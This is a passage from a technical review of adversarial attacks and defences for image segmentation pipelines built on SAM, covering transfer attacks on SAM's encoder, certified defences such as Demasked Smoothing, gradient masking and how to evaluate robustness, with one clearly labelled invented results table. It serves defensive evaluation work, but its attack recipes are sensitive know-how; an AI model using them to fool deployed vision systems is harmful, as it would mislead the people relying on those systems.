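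Croce and colleagues found that training with the losses they had designed for attacks worked no better than training with cross-entropy. The Jensen–Shannon loss, for example, gives little weight to pixels that are already badly misclassified, which is useful in an attack but not in training, where the aim is to correct those pixels. The researchers also included the background as a class. Developers often leave background pixels out of training and scoring, but an attacker can change those pixels like any others.

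A public robust backbone and five attack steps are the sensible starting point for a pipeline with a fixed list of classes. The strongest test of such a model is still the ten-attack evaluation by Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, where the model preserved large objects far better than small ones.

### Adapting 512 numbers in SAM

Adversarial training of all of SAM's parameters would be expensive, and it could destroy much of what the model learned from its original data. Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust SAM*, changed only 512 numbers instead. (Their model is unrelated to the RobustSAM for degraded images in the *BREPS* tests.)

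Perturbations made for a point prompt often fail against a box, so the defence first needs an attack that works with whatever prompt the user chooses. The cross-prompt attack sets each channel of the encoder's features to zero in turn and measures how much the mask changes, once with a point and once with a box. It takes the five most influential channels for each kind of prompt and keeps those that appear in both lists. Gradient steps then push these shared channels towards the negative of their original values.

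Long and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the IoU between the attacked and clean masks fell below 0.5 under both prompts. With a budget of 16, the attack succeeded on 60.2% of COCO images, compared with 35.7% for an attack designed for boxes and 11.4% for one designed for points. Against SAM 2, it succeeded on 32.8%.

The defence works on the convolutional layers at the end of SAM's encoder. Singular value decomposition splits a layer's weight matrix W into three parts:

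W = U P Vᵀ

The rows of Vᵀ pick out patterns in the input, the diagonal matrix P multiplies each pattern by a gain, and U turns the results into output features. Long and colleagues froze U and V and trained only the gains, using attacked images with their correct masks. If an attack adds a disturbance of size 2 along a pattern with a gain of 3, a disturbance of size 6 reaches the decoder. Lowering the gain to 1 reduces that to 2, but it also shrinks any useful information along the same pattern by the same factor.

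The table gives SAM's mIoU before and after the adaptation. SA-1B is the dataset on which Meta trained SAM.

| Dataset | Cross-prompt attack | Clean, point prompt | Clean, box prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 6.4% → 35.0% | 53.5% → 71.3% | 87.1% → 80.9% |
| COCO | 5.9% → 29.6% | 38.1% → 54.8% | 78.8% → 64.2% |
| SA-1B | 8.1% → 36.0% | 32.0% → 28.7% | 94.0% → 74.0% |

The improvement with clean points on VOC and COCO probably comes mostly from training on masks of whole objects, rather than from greater robustness. This training teaches the model to choose the whole object when a click is ambiguous, which may also explain some of the gain under attack.

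With boxes, the adaptation lowers scores on clean images by 6 to 20 points. The break-even formula for patch removers, L / (L + G), applies here too. On VOC, the defence loses 6.2 points on clean images and gains 28.6 on attacked ones, so it would raise average mask quality only if attackers had perturbed more than about 18% of the photographs. On SA-1B, the threshold is 42%. These figures are rough, and a builder who fears one attacked image more than many slightly worse masks could still use the defence.

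Adapting more parameters gave worse results. A method that trains 144,000 parameters reached 27.0% under the cross-prompt attack on VOC and lowered the clean score with boxes to 63.4%. Retraining nearly the whole model gave 8.7% under the attack and a clean score of 38.2%, and Long and colleagues attribute these poor results to overfitting. Their comparison shows that a small adaptation is safer when attacked training images are scarce, but not how well full adversarial training would do with SAM's original amount of data.

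Long and colleagues evaluated the defence on prepared sets of adversarial images but don't describe recomputing the attacks against the adapted model. An attacker who has the new gains can take them into account when computing an attack.

### A stronger test on SAM 2

Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues (2026) ran that missing test on video in *Distractors are the Real Enemy*. Their attack on SAM 2.1 looks for distractors, which are other regions the tracker could confuse with its target, such as a second cow. It tracks the target in the clean and attacked videos side by side and records which regions gain support as the perturbation develops. The perturbation then weakens the mask on the target and strengthens it on those regions.

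They also applied the defence by Long and colleagues to SAM 2.1. They trained the gains in the last block of the image encoder on attacked frames from 5,000 videos, then recomputed their own attack against the defended model. A second defence, which needs no training, ranks the stored memories by the model's confidence and multiplies them by weights from 0.75 to 1.25, so that low-confidence frames have less influence.

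Tracking quality is the average IoU between the correct box and the box around the predicted mask, measured on 104 clips of 100 frames:

| Defence | Every frame perturbed, budget 8 | First frame only, budget 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| None | 0.420 | 0.076 |
| Weighted memories | 0.476 | 0.101 |
| Adapted gains | 0.515 | 0.129 |
| Both | 0.532 | 0.133 |

The adapted gains recovered 23% of the quality lost when the attack covered every frame, but only 7% when it covered just the first frame. Adding the weighted memories barely helped. Gebremedhin and colleagues don't report the defended trackers' scores on unattacked video, so it is unknown whether the defense reduces normal performance. Versions of SAM 2 with memory designed to resist distractors also degraded sharply under the attack.

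The first-frame result looks inconsistent with the UCD tests on SAM 3, where perturbing one frame lowered average precision on the rest of the clip by only 4 points. The prompt may explain the difference. SAM 2 gets its target from the first frame alone, so an error there affects every later frame, while SAM 3 searches for the phrase again on every frame. Gebremedhin and colleagues also computed a new perturbation for each video, whereas UCD uses one pattern for all images. Either way, someone who tracks an object with SAM 2 should take the first frame from a moment or a camera that an attacker can't influence.

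A limited search found no published defence that hardens SAM 3's image encoder. In the UCD study, Wang and colleagues retrained only the layers after the encoder, with little benefit. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes Robust CLIP, which fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on unlabelled adversarial examples so that every task built on it gains some robustness. The same approach would be worth trying on SAM 3, because every prompt to it also depends on one image encoder. Until someone does, a builder should assume that SAM 3 offers no protection against a white-box attacker.

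### Training the segmenter and classifier together

The purpose of a robust mask is to help the system label the object correctly. In 2023, Sitawarin and colleagues proposed part-based models, which have two stages, both trained for that purpose. A segmenter first marks the object's parts, such as a head, a torso and legs. A very small classifier then names the object from the map of parts, without receiving the photograph itself.

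Both stages train together on attacked images. A simplified form of the objective is

min over θ of E[ max over δ of (1 − c) · L_class + c · L_parts ]

L_class is the error in the final label, L_parts is the error in the part map, and c sets the balance between them. An attack that makes the outline of a leg ragged but leaves the label right hardly changes L_class, while one that turns the head into background and flips the label raises both terms. Training therefore concentrates on mask errors that change the label, which a segmenter hardened separately cannot identify.

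On three datasets, the part-based models were more accurate than an adversarially trained ResNet-50, both with and without an attack. At equal robustness, their clean accuracy was up to 15 points higher. This is unusual because most defences lower clean accuracy. Part of the advantage comes from the additional labels, which somebody has to make by outlining the parts of the training objects.

With this design, a sticker on the cow's flank can affect the classifier only by altering the part map, because its colours never reach the classifier. The classifier also can't use any colour or texture that the part labels don't record, so the design is better suited to objects with distinct parts than to telling apart two similar species of mushroom. The segmenter still takes in the background, which an attacker can still perturb. The part-based model is trained against such perturbations, up to the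 size limit used in training, rather than relying on the mask to remove them.

### Checking whether overlapping crops agree

A system can try to detect an attack, rather than resist it, and send the photograph to a person. In 2018, Chaowei Xiao and colleagues proposed a check based on spatial consistency. (*Noise or Signal* is by a different Xiao.) The check picks random pairs of overlapping crops, segments each crop separately, and compares the labels where the crops overlap. On a clean photograph, the labels mostly agree. A perturbation optimised for the whole image tends to affect each crop differently, so the labels conflict and the average mIoU between them falls.

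An attacker who knows about the check has to cause the same wrong labels in every crop that the code might choose. The 2018 study tried this by including several random crops in the attack, and reported that the check still worked well with enough pairs. This was a fair adaptive test for its time, but its attacks predate SegPGD and SEA, and the half-batch models show how much a robustness result can change when attacks improve. An attacker could average the gradient over hundreds of random crops, so the check should be tested against such an attack before anyone relies on it.

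Halmosi and Jelasity discuss two other detectors, one comparing a network's outputs on several tasks and the other comparing the outputs of several models. They don't regard either as a hard defence, because an attacker can manipulate all the outputs together.

Spatial consistency has another weakness in a pipeline that looks for one object. If a perturbation makes SAM 3 return nothing for "cow" in the whole photograph and in every crop, a check that counts two empty masks as agreement would pass the image. The pipeline therefore still needs its separate rule for empty masks.

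Filtering out the perturbation before segmentation has an even weaker record. Croce and colleagues note that the published filters for segmenters had been tested only against limited attacks, and that stronger attacks had already defeated similar filters for classifiers.

### Certificates against small perturbations

Certification proves that a segmentation is robust instead of testing it against better and better attacks. Marc Fischer, Baader and Vechev adapted randomised smoothing to segmentation in 2021. Their system adds random noise to many copies of the photograph, segments each copy and counts the labels at every pixel. If one label is common enough at a pixel, the system returns it with a guarantee, and otherwise it abstains at that pixel.

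Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and τ the share of noisy copies that must agree. The guarantee covers every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.25 × 0.674 = 0.17, or 43 on the scale from 0 to 255.

A certified radius of 43 is small for a whole image. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values, and changing each by just 1 gives an ℓ2 norm of √150,528 ≈ 388, nine times the certified radius. The certificate covers a change of 43 to a single colour value, but not a faint pattern across the whole image like the ones that defeat SAM 3.

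The system estimates the vote from a finite number of noisy copies, so each guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. If that chance were 0.1% per pixel, about 50 of the 50,176 pixels would have false guarantees. Fischer and colleagues therefore apply a statistical correction so that, with high probability, all the guarantees in an image are correct at once. The segmenter also has to work on noisy photographs, which lowers its accuracy. Votes are most likely to split along an object's outline, where a cut-out needs to be precise.

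### Demasked Smoothing

To defend against adversarial patches, *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) hides columns in copies of the photograph instead of adding noise. The method, Demasked Smoothing, works with any existing segmenter and needs no training. It relies on the patch being absent from most of the copies, whereas Segment and Complete tries to find the patch.

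The version that recovers the correct labels works as follows:

1. The code divides the photograph into columns as wide as the largest patch it has to withstand, and numbers them 1 to 5 repeatedly from left to right.
2. It makes five copies. The first shows only the columns numbered 1, the second only those numbered 2, and so on.
3. An inpainting network fills in the hidden four-fifths of each copy.
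4. The segmenter labels each completed copy, and every pixel receives the label that most copies give it.

A patch no wider than a column can overlap at most two neighbouring columns, so it can influence at most two copies. In general, if a patch can touch at most T of K copies, then K = 2T + 1 leaves at least T + 1 untouched. If the untouched copies agree on the right label, they outvote the rest. With T = 2, this takes five copies and the vote is at worst 3 to 2, whereas four copies could tie.

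The certificate requires all five copies to agree because nobody knows in advance which ones a patch will touch. If four copies label a pixel "cow" and one labels it "sand", a patch that changes two of the "cow" votes to "sand" makes "sand" the majority by 3 to 2. If all five label it "cow", the same patch still leaves "cow" ahead by 3 to 2.

The argument also works in reverse, which matters in deployment because the system has only the photograph it receives. An attacked photograph differs from the clean one by a single patch, so if all five copies of the attacked photograph agree at a pixel, the clean photograph would have received the same label there. The attacker can still disrupt the agreement, which may leave the attacked photograph with fewer certified pixels than the clean one.

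A second version only detects attacks. It makes copies of the photograph, each with one strip hidden, so that at least one copy completely hides each possible patch. If the strip is W″ pixels wide and the patch is W′ pixels wide, the strip can move by up to W″ − W′ + 1 pixels between copies. For a patch 22 pixels wide in a photograph 224 pixels wide, strips of 22 pixels would need 203 copies, while strips of 40 pixels would need 11. The system keeps the segmenter's original output and raises an alert at every pixel where the output for any copy differs from it.

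Yatsura and colleagues tested both versions on ADE20K with BEiT-B, a transformer-based segmenter:

| | Recovery, patch of 0.5% | Detection, patch of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| mIoU without an attack | 24.92% | 53.08% |
| Pixels certified and correct | 46.22% | 63.55% |
| Certified recall, average over classes | 12.98% | 32.55% |
| Certified recall, large classes only | 41.26% | 57.33% |
| False alerts on correctly labelled pixels | Not applicable | 20.04% |

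In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, 0.5% of the area is a square of about 16 by 16 pixels, and 1% is about 22 by 22. The two percentages of certified pixels aren't comparable, because guaranteeing an alert is weaker than guaranteeing a correct label.

Recovery more than halves the segmenter's mIoU, which is unsurprising when each copy shows only a fifth of the scene. On COCO-Stuff-10K, another labelled scene dataset, a PSPNet's mIoU fell less, from 37.76% to 21.94%, but only 29.51% of pixels were certified and correct.

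The share of certified pixels also overstates how useful the method is for producing a foreground mask. Certified recall, the share of a class's pixels with a certified correct label, averages 13% over all classes but 41% over the large ones, which include sky, road and buildings. Much of the certified area is therefore background that a masking pipeline would discard. Small objects are hard to certify under any method because a patch can cover them completely.

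These results depend on inpainting. In a comparison on 200 images with another segmenter, Demasked Smoothing had an mIoU of 19.09%, while an older scheme that segmented the masked copies directly had 0.42%.

Processing is slow. Using five data-centre graphics cards, Yatsura and colleagues needed 1.2 hours for recovery on 2,000 images and two hours for detection, or about 11 and 18 seconds per image on one card. The builder also has to specify the maximum patch size in advance, and the proof covers only one patch. Two patches could touch four copies, so recovery would need nine copies, each showing even less of the scene.

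### Why certified pixels don't certify the label

Suppose that Demasked Smoothing certifies 46% of the pixels in a photograph of a cow. Under attack, the classifier receives

x̃′ = x′⊙m′ + b⊙(1−m′)

where x′ is the photograph with the patch and m′ is the mask that the segmenter returns for it. The certificate fixes m′ at 46% of the pixels and leaves about 27,000 of the 50,176 without a guarantee. The attacker may be unable to control all of these, but nothing proves that the cow's head will stay in the mask, or that the classifier will still answer "cow" without it.

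Even a certificate for every pixel of the mask wouldn't always protect the classifier from a patch. If the patch lies on the cow, a correct mask keeps it, and the certificate doesn't cover the colours inside the mask.

The builder can certify the label by putting the vote at the end of the pipeline. Each of the five inpainted copies goes through the segmenter and the classifier, and a vote over the five resulting labels decides the label for the photograph. If all five labels are "cow", a patch can change at most two of them, wherever it lies. The same proof applies because it doesn't depend on how each copy is processed before the vote. Yatsura and colleagues also mention PatchCleanser, an earlier certified defence that works with any image classifier, and a complete masking pipeline counts as one.

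Such a certificate would hold just as well for a classifier without a mask. Adding the segmenter makes sense only if it leads the copies to agree on the right label more often. The builder can measure this by running the vote with and without the segmenter.

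## Testing the whole pipeline against an informed attacker

Few pipelines have a certificate of robustness, so a builder usually has to judge one by attacking it as hard as possible. A weak attack is worse than none because its results are falsely reassuring. Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen published defences they examined, although the developers of nearly all of them had already tried adaptive attacks. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), there is still no defence that satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

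### The joint objective

An attacker changes the photograph before the segmenter runs, so the same perturbation affects both the pixels and the mask. With M as the segmenter, C as the classifier and black as the fill, the attacker solves

max over δ of L( C( (x+δ)⊙M(x+δ) ), y ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

In a test with oracle masks, a fixed mask m replaces M(x+δ).

This matters because a change in the mask can alter the classifier's input by far more than the budget. For small changes, and with b as the fill, the edited image changes by about

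Δx̃ ≈ M·Δx + (x − b)·ΔM

The first term is the perturbation, which never exceeds ε, and the second comes from the mask. For example, suppose a sand pixel has a value of 200, the fill is black and the budget is 8. The classifier receives a 0 there as long as the mask blanks the pixel. If the perturbation flips the mask at that pixel, the value jumps to about 200, which is 25 times the budget. Adversarial training at a budget of 8 doesn't prepare a classifier for a change that large.

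### Three routes to a wrong label

The joint attack can succeed in three ways:

1. The segmenter cuts the object, or the part that identifies it, out of the mask.
2. The mask admits background that the attacker controls, such as a sticker on the sand.
3. The mask stays right, and the perturbation on the object fools the classifier.

An attacker who can change only the background has to use one of the first two routes. A universal perturbation such as AdvPCS, which removes most of SAM 3's masks, makes the first route possible.

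After an attack succeeds, the evaluator can find out which route the attack took by combining clean and attacked parts. Let x′ be the attacked photograph, m the correct mask, and m′ the mask the segmenter returns for x′.

| Image given to the classifier | A wrong label means that |
|---|---|
| x⊙m⊙m′ (clean object, minus whatever the attacked mask lost) | losing part of the object is enough |
| x⊙m + x′⊙m′⊙(1−m) (clean object, plus the background that the attacked mask let in) | the admitted background is enough |
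| x′⊙m (attacked object, correct mask) | the perturbation on the object is enough |

If the classifier gets all three right, only the combination fools it. The first two failures require a better segmenter, and the last requires a better classifier. When failures are spread over all three kinds, the builder could train both stages together, as in part-based models.

### Why a hard mask hides gradients

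PGD follows the gradient, but a hard mask doesn't provide a useful one. SAM marks a pixel as foreground if its score s is positive. Suppose a pixel on the cow scores 0.8. Lowering the score to 0.7 brings the attack closer to erasing the pixel, but the mask value is still 1, so the loss doesn't change. The gradient through the threshold is zero, so the term with ΔM disappears and PGD proceeds as if the mask were fixed. The pipeline may therefore look robust even though a slightly larger change would erase the cow.

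*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* calls this a shattered gradient. Seven of the nine defences it examined from a 2018 conference relied on shattered or otherwise unusable gradients. Attacks designed to get round the problem defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

One remedy is a soft mask, which replaces the threshold with a smooth curve:

M = 1 / (1 + e^(−s/T))

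With T = 1, a score of 0.8 gives a mask value of 0.69 and a slope of 0.21, so the attacker can now measure progress. Confident pixels are still a problem because the slope at a score of 8 is only about 0.0003. Raising T to 4 increases that slope to 0.026, nearly 80 times as much.

A soft mask can also mislead the attack. If the attack lowers the mask values on the cow to 0.6, the cow appears at 60% of its brightness, which may be enough to change the label. But the deployed pipeline turns 0.6 back into 1, so the cow returns to full brightness and the attack fails.

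Evaluators therefore often use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which substitutes an approximate gradient. The attack computes the pipeline's output with the real, hard mask and treats the mask as soft only when calculating the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients* reports that using the approximation in both the forward and backward passes was far less effective against one defence and ineffective against another. Because each substitute gradient is slightly wrong, the attack often needs more steps.

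The simplest substitute treats a whole processing step as if it returned its input unchanged. This works for mild noise removal, where the output is nearly the same as the input. It works poorly for a step that blacks out most of a photograph, so there the evaluator should replace only the threshold. Choosing the highest-scoring mask and rounding the corners of a crop to whole pixels are also non-differentiable and should be handled the same way.

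Besides a usable gradient, an attack needs a loss that reflects whether the final label is wrong. An attack that maximises the error in the mask may add a large area of plain sand, which lowers the IoU a lot but leaves the label correct. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, since even a perfect optimiser could maximise it without causing a misclassification. When attacking the mask, the evaluator should try several targets, such as an empty mask, a mask without the head and a mask of some other object, and judge each by the final label.

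Some results are signs that gradients are still hidden. Most of these checks appear both in *Obfuscated Gradients* and in the guidelines by Carlini and colleagues:

- A single large step does more damage than many small ones.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful. With a very large budget over the whole photograph, accuracy should fall at least to the level of guessing.
- Random noise finds errors that PGD misses. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 random tries per image.
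- An attack without gradients succeeds where PGD fails. The Boundary Attack, for example, uses only the final label, so a hard mask can't mislead it in the same way, but it needs many more queries.

They also advise doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack has really finished.

Another useful check is to compare attacks that use the full gradient with attacks that use a substitute. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) did this for models that imitate eye fixations, some of which crop the image. Attacks with the full gradient always worked better, which suggests that the gradient wasn't obscured in those models. The comparison used only two photographs, of a panda and a frog, so it illustrates the method well but is weak evidence about the models.

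### When SAM breaks, so do models built on it

The mask is often the easier target. In *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, Croce and Hein (2023) found that attacking only the image encoder with a budget of 1 often changed the masks drastically.

A builder might hope to escape such attacks by fine-tuning SAM on private data. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, tested that hope. Their attacker has the public SAM and the photograph, but doesn't know the fine-tuned model's task, training data or parameters. The attack, UMI-GRAT, has two stages:

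1. Before any target photograph arrives, the attacker uses 20,000 ordinary images to find one perturbation that disturbs SAM's features on most of them and adapts quickly to a new image.
2. For each target photograph, the attack starts from that perturbation and takes ten steps, with a budget of 10, to push the features further from their clean values. It adds random noise to the gradients to imitate the unknown changes that fine-tuning made.

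One of the attacked models outlines organs in CT scans. The attack lowered its Dice score, which is twice the overlap of two masks divided by the sum of their areas, from 81.88% to 5.22%. The best of the earlier attacks that Xia and colleagues tried lowered it only to 25.7%. For a single mask, a Dice score of 5.22% corresponds to an IoU of about 2.7%.

The noise accounted for most of the attack's improvement. The basic attack reduced the victim model's Dice score to 40.83%. Adding only the prepared starting point reduced it to 37.54%, while adding only the noise reduced it to 6.34%. The victim's decoder was newly trained, so the damage must have come through the encoder, which was taken from SAM.

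VeSCA, the attack in *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), needs far less preparation. It uses SAM's encoder, the photographs from the victim's task and about 40 images from SAM's training data. It first moves a photograph's features away from their clean values and towards the average features of those 40 images, because SAM's gradients indicate the victim's weaknesses more reliably on images that resemble SAM's training data.

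VeSCA then looks for a region of harmful perturbations. It builds four simplices, each a tetrahedron whose corners are four attacked versions of the photograph. Each point in a simplex is a weighted average of its corners. The optimisation makes the region large while keeping its points harmful to SAM, and the attack then picks one of those points at random. A perturbation that works only at one exact point may fail once fine-tuning has shifted the model slightly. A large harmful region is more likely to overlap with the perturbations that fool the fine-tuned model.

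Qin and colleagues compared VeSCA with UMI-GRAT and with Attack-SAM, the older attack on SAM's mask scores, all at a budget of 10:

| Task and measure | No attack | Attack-SAM | UMI-GRAT | VeSCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadows, balanced error rate | 1.0% | 1.4% | 12.0% | 13.2% |
| Camouflaged objects (CAMO), structural similarity | 0.847 | 0.658 | 0.335 | 0.316 |
| Roads in overhead images, recall | 67.9% | 47.1% | 23.0% | 20.0% |
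| Grounded SAM, average precision | 51.3% | 46.4% | 32.8% | 28.9% |

Grounded SAM combines SAM with a text-driven detector. The balanced error rate averages the errors on shadow and non-shadow pixels, so higher is worse. For the other measures, lower is worse.

VeSCA's advantage over UMI-GRAT is modest. The paper's headline improvement of 12.7% is relative, and equals 2.9 points of road recall. Attack-SAM, which targets SAM's complete output, transfers poorly, so an evaluator with a fine-tuned segmenter should attack the encoder's features as well as the masks.

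The damage also varies a lot by task. The medical model became useless, but the shadow detector still gets most pixels right. Its balanced error rate rose thirteenfold to 13.2%, compared with 50% for a model that marked no shadows.

All these victim models reuse SAM's encoder or SAM itself, and none is a classifier that receives SAM's masks. Fine-tuning doesn't remove the weakness, but neither study measured how often a masking pipeline returns the wrong label. A bad mask may still leave enough of the cow for the classifier to recognise it, so the builder has to test the label directly.

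### Ten photographs, three attacks

The test needs three attacks on every photograph:

1. With the mask held fixed, the evaluator computes the mask once from the clean photograph and runs PGD on the classifier alone.
2. In the mask-only attack, the evaluator attacks the segmenter and ignores the classifier.
3. In the joint attack, the evaluator uses the joint objective with a soft mask or a substitute gradient. It makes sense to start some runs from the perturbations that the other two attacks found.

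After each attack, the evaluator saves the result as an ordinary image file and runs the complete pipeline on it. The pipeline must compute a new mask for scoring, even if the attack held the mask fixed while searching for a perturbation.

The joint attack can get stuck where a simpler attack succeeds, even though in theory it covers the other two, so a photograph counts as robust only if the pipeline labels it correctly after all three. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls this attack bundling. In his example, there are two images and two attacks, and each attack fools the model on a different image. The model's error rate is 50% under either attack alone, but an attacker who picks the better attack for each image fools it on both.

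These are **invented** results for ten photographs of cows. "Worst case" means that the model gave the right label under every attack on it.

| Photograph | Mask held fixed | Mask only | Joint | Pipeline, worst case | No mask, worst case | Oracle mask, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
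| 3 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 4 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 5 | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 6 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 7 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 8 | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 9 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
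| Accuracy | 70% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 30% | 80% |

The segmenter misses the cow in photograph 10 even without an attack. This also counts as a failure under attack, because an attacker can leave the photograph unchanged.

Attacking only the classifier would give a figure of 70%, and reporting only the most damaging of the three attacks would give 40%. The worst-case figure is 20%, because simpler attacks defeated photographs 5 and 8, which the joint attack missed. That 20% is an upper limit, since a fourth attack might defeat photograph 1 or 2.

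With oracle masks, the kind that Vaishnavi and colleagues used, masking seems to raise accuracy under attack from 30% to 80%. With the real segmenter, accuracy is 20%, slightly worse than with no mask. Photograph 3 shows this most clearly, because the unmasked classifier withstands every attack on it and the pipeline doesn't. A better segmenter could help with the six photographs (3, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) that are classified correctly under attack with an oracle mask but not in the pipeline. Photographs 7 and 8 are misclassified even with a perfect mask, so they need a more robust classifier.

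A fair comparison requires giving the unmasked classifier the same kind of training and attacking it with equal determination. It also requires far more than ten photographs, because a difference between two and three successes out of ten could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 photographs, the margin of error on each of those two accuracies would be a little under three points.

If the pipeline includes random steps, a perturbation that works once may fail the next time. Goodfellow suggests choosing the attack that does best on average over several runs.

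### When the mask is empty or implausible

All the attacks should run with the pipeline's fallback rule switched on, because an attacker can trigger that rule deliberately.

Falling back on the full photograph restores the original weakness, although the attacker still needs one perturbation that both empties the mask and fools the classifier on the unmasked image, which may be harder than doing either alone. But if a budget of 1 is enough to ruin the mask, as it often was for Croce and Hein, most of a budget of 8 remains for attacking the classifier. A classifier trained only on masked images may do especially badly here, because its training images had no backgrounds.

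Returning "no decision" avoids the wrong label but lets an attacker deny service. In an invented example, a system processes 10,000 photographs a day and returns no decision on 2% of them, so staff check 200 on a normal day. They can check at most 500. If an attacker can empty the mask on 400 photographs, the total rises to 400 + 2% of 9,600 = 592, and the staff can't keep up. A universal perturbation added to a camera's output could send every photograph to the staff.

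Which failure is worse depends on what the system is used for. At a gate that stays closed until the system recognises a vehicle, an attacker who causes "no decision" gains only a delay. With a camera that has to raise an alarm when a person appears, "no decision" may let the attacker pass without triggering the alarm.

The evaluator should therefore report right labels, wrong labels and undecided cases separately, and run one set of attacks aimed at causing wrong labels and another aimed at forcing abstention. Carlini and colleagues also ask for a curve of accuracy on clean images against the rejection threshold. A rule that rejects every doubtful mask looks very safe under attack, but it may also reject so many unattacked images in conditions such as fog that the system is useless there.

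In the ten-photograph example, suppose every successful attack on photographs 4, 5 and 6 worked by emptying the mask. With abstention, the pipeline's worst-case result changes from two right and eight wrong to two right, three undecided and five wrong. But the attacker didn't account for the new rule in those attacks. An attacker who knows the rule will aim for a mask that passes, such as one covering only the cow's hindquarters or a neat outline of a parasol. The evaluator has to add a penalty for rejected masks to the attack's loss and run the attacks again before counting the three undecided cases as an improvement.

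### A checklist for published claims

A reader can check most claims about masking and robustness with a few questions:

- Who made the masks? If annotators drew them, or the researchers chose them using the true label, the result is a best case. Only masks from the segmenter that will run in deployment say anything about the deployed pipeline.
- Which pixels could the attacker change? A test confined to the foreground can't reveal an attack through the background, and a test confined to the background leaves out attacks on the object. The unmasked model should face an attacker with the same reach.
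- Did anyone attack the segmenter? Tong and colleagues objected to earlier masking defences because they assumed reliable segmentation at prediction time. The paper should state that the pipeline recomputed the mask from the perturbed image.
- How did the attack get a gradient through the mask? If the paper mentions a hard threshold but no soft mask, substitute gradient or gradient-free attack, PGD probably treated the mask as fixed.
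- How did the researchers combine several attacks? Accuracy should count only the images that survived all of them.
- What happened to empty masks? Leaving them out of the average, or counting every abstention as a success, can hide the most effective attack.
- What did the mask cost on clean images, and how did the same classifier do without it?
- Can someone else run the whole defence? Carlini and colleagues ask for the code, the trained models and a one-line script that takes an image through every step. For a masking pipeline, that script has to include the segmenter and the fallback rule.
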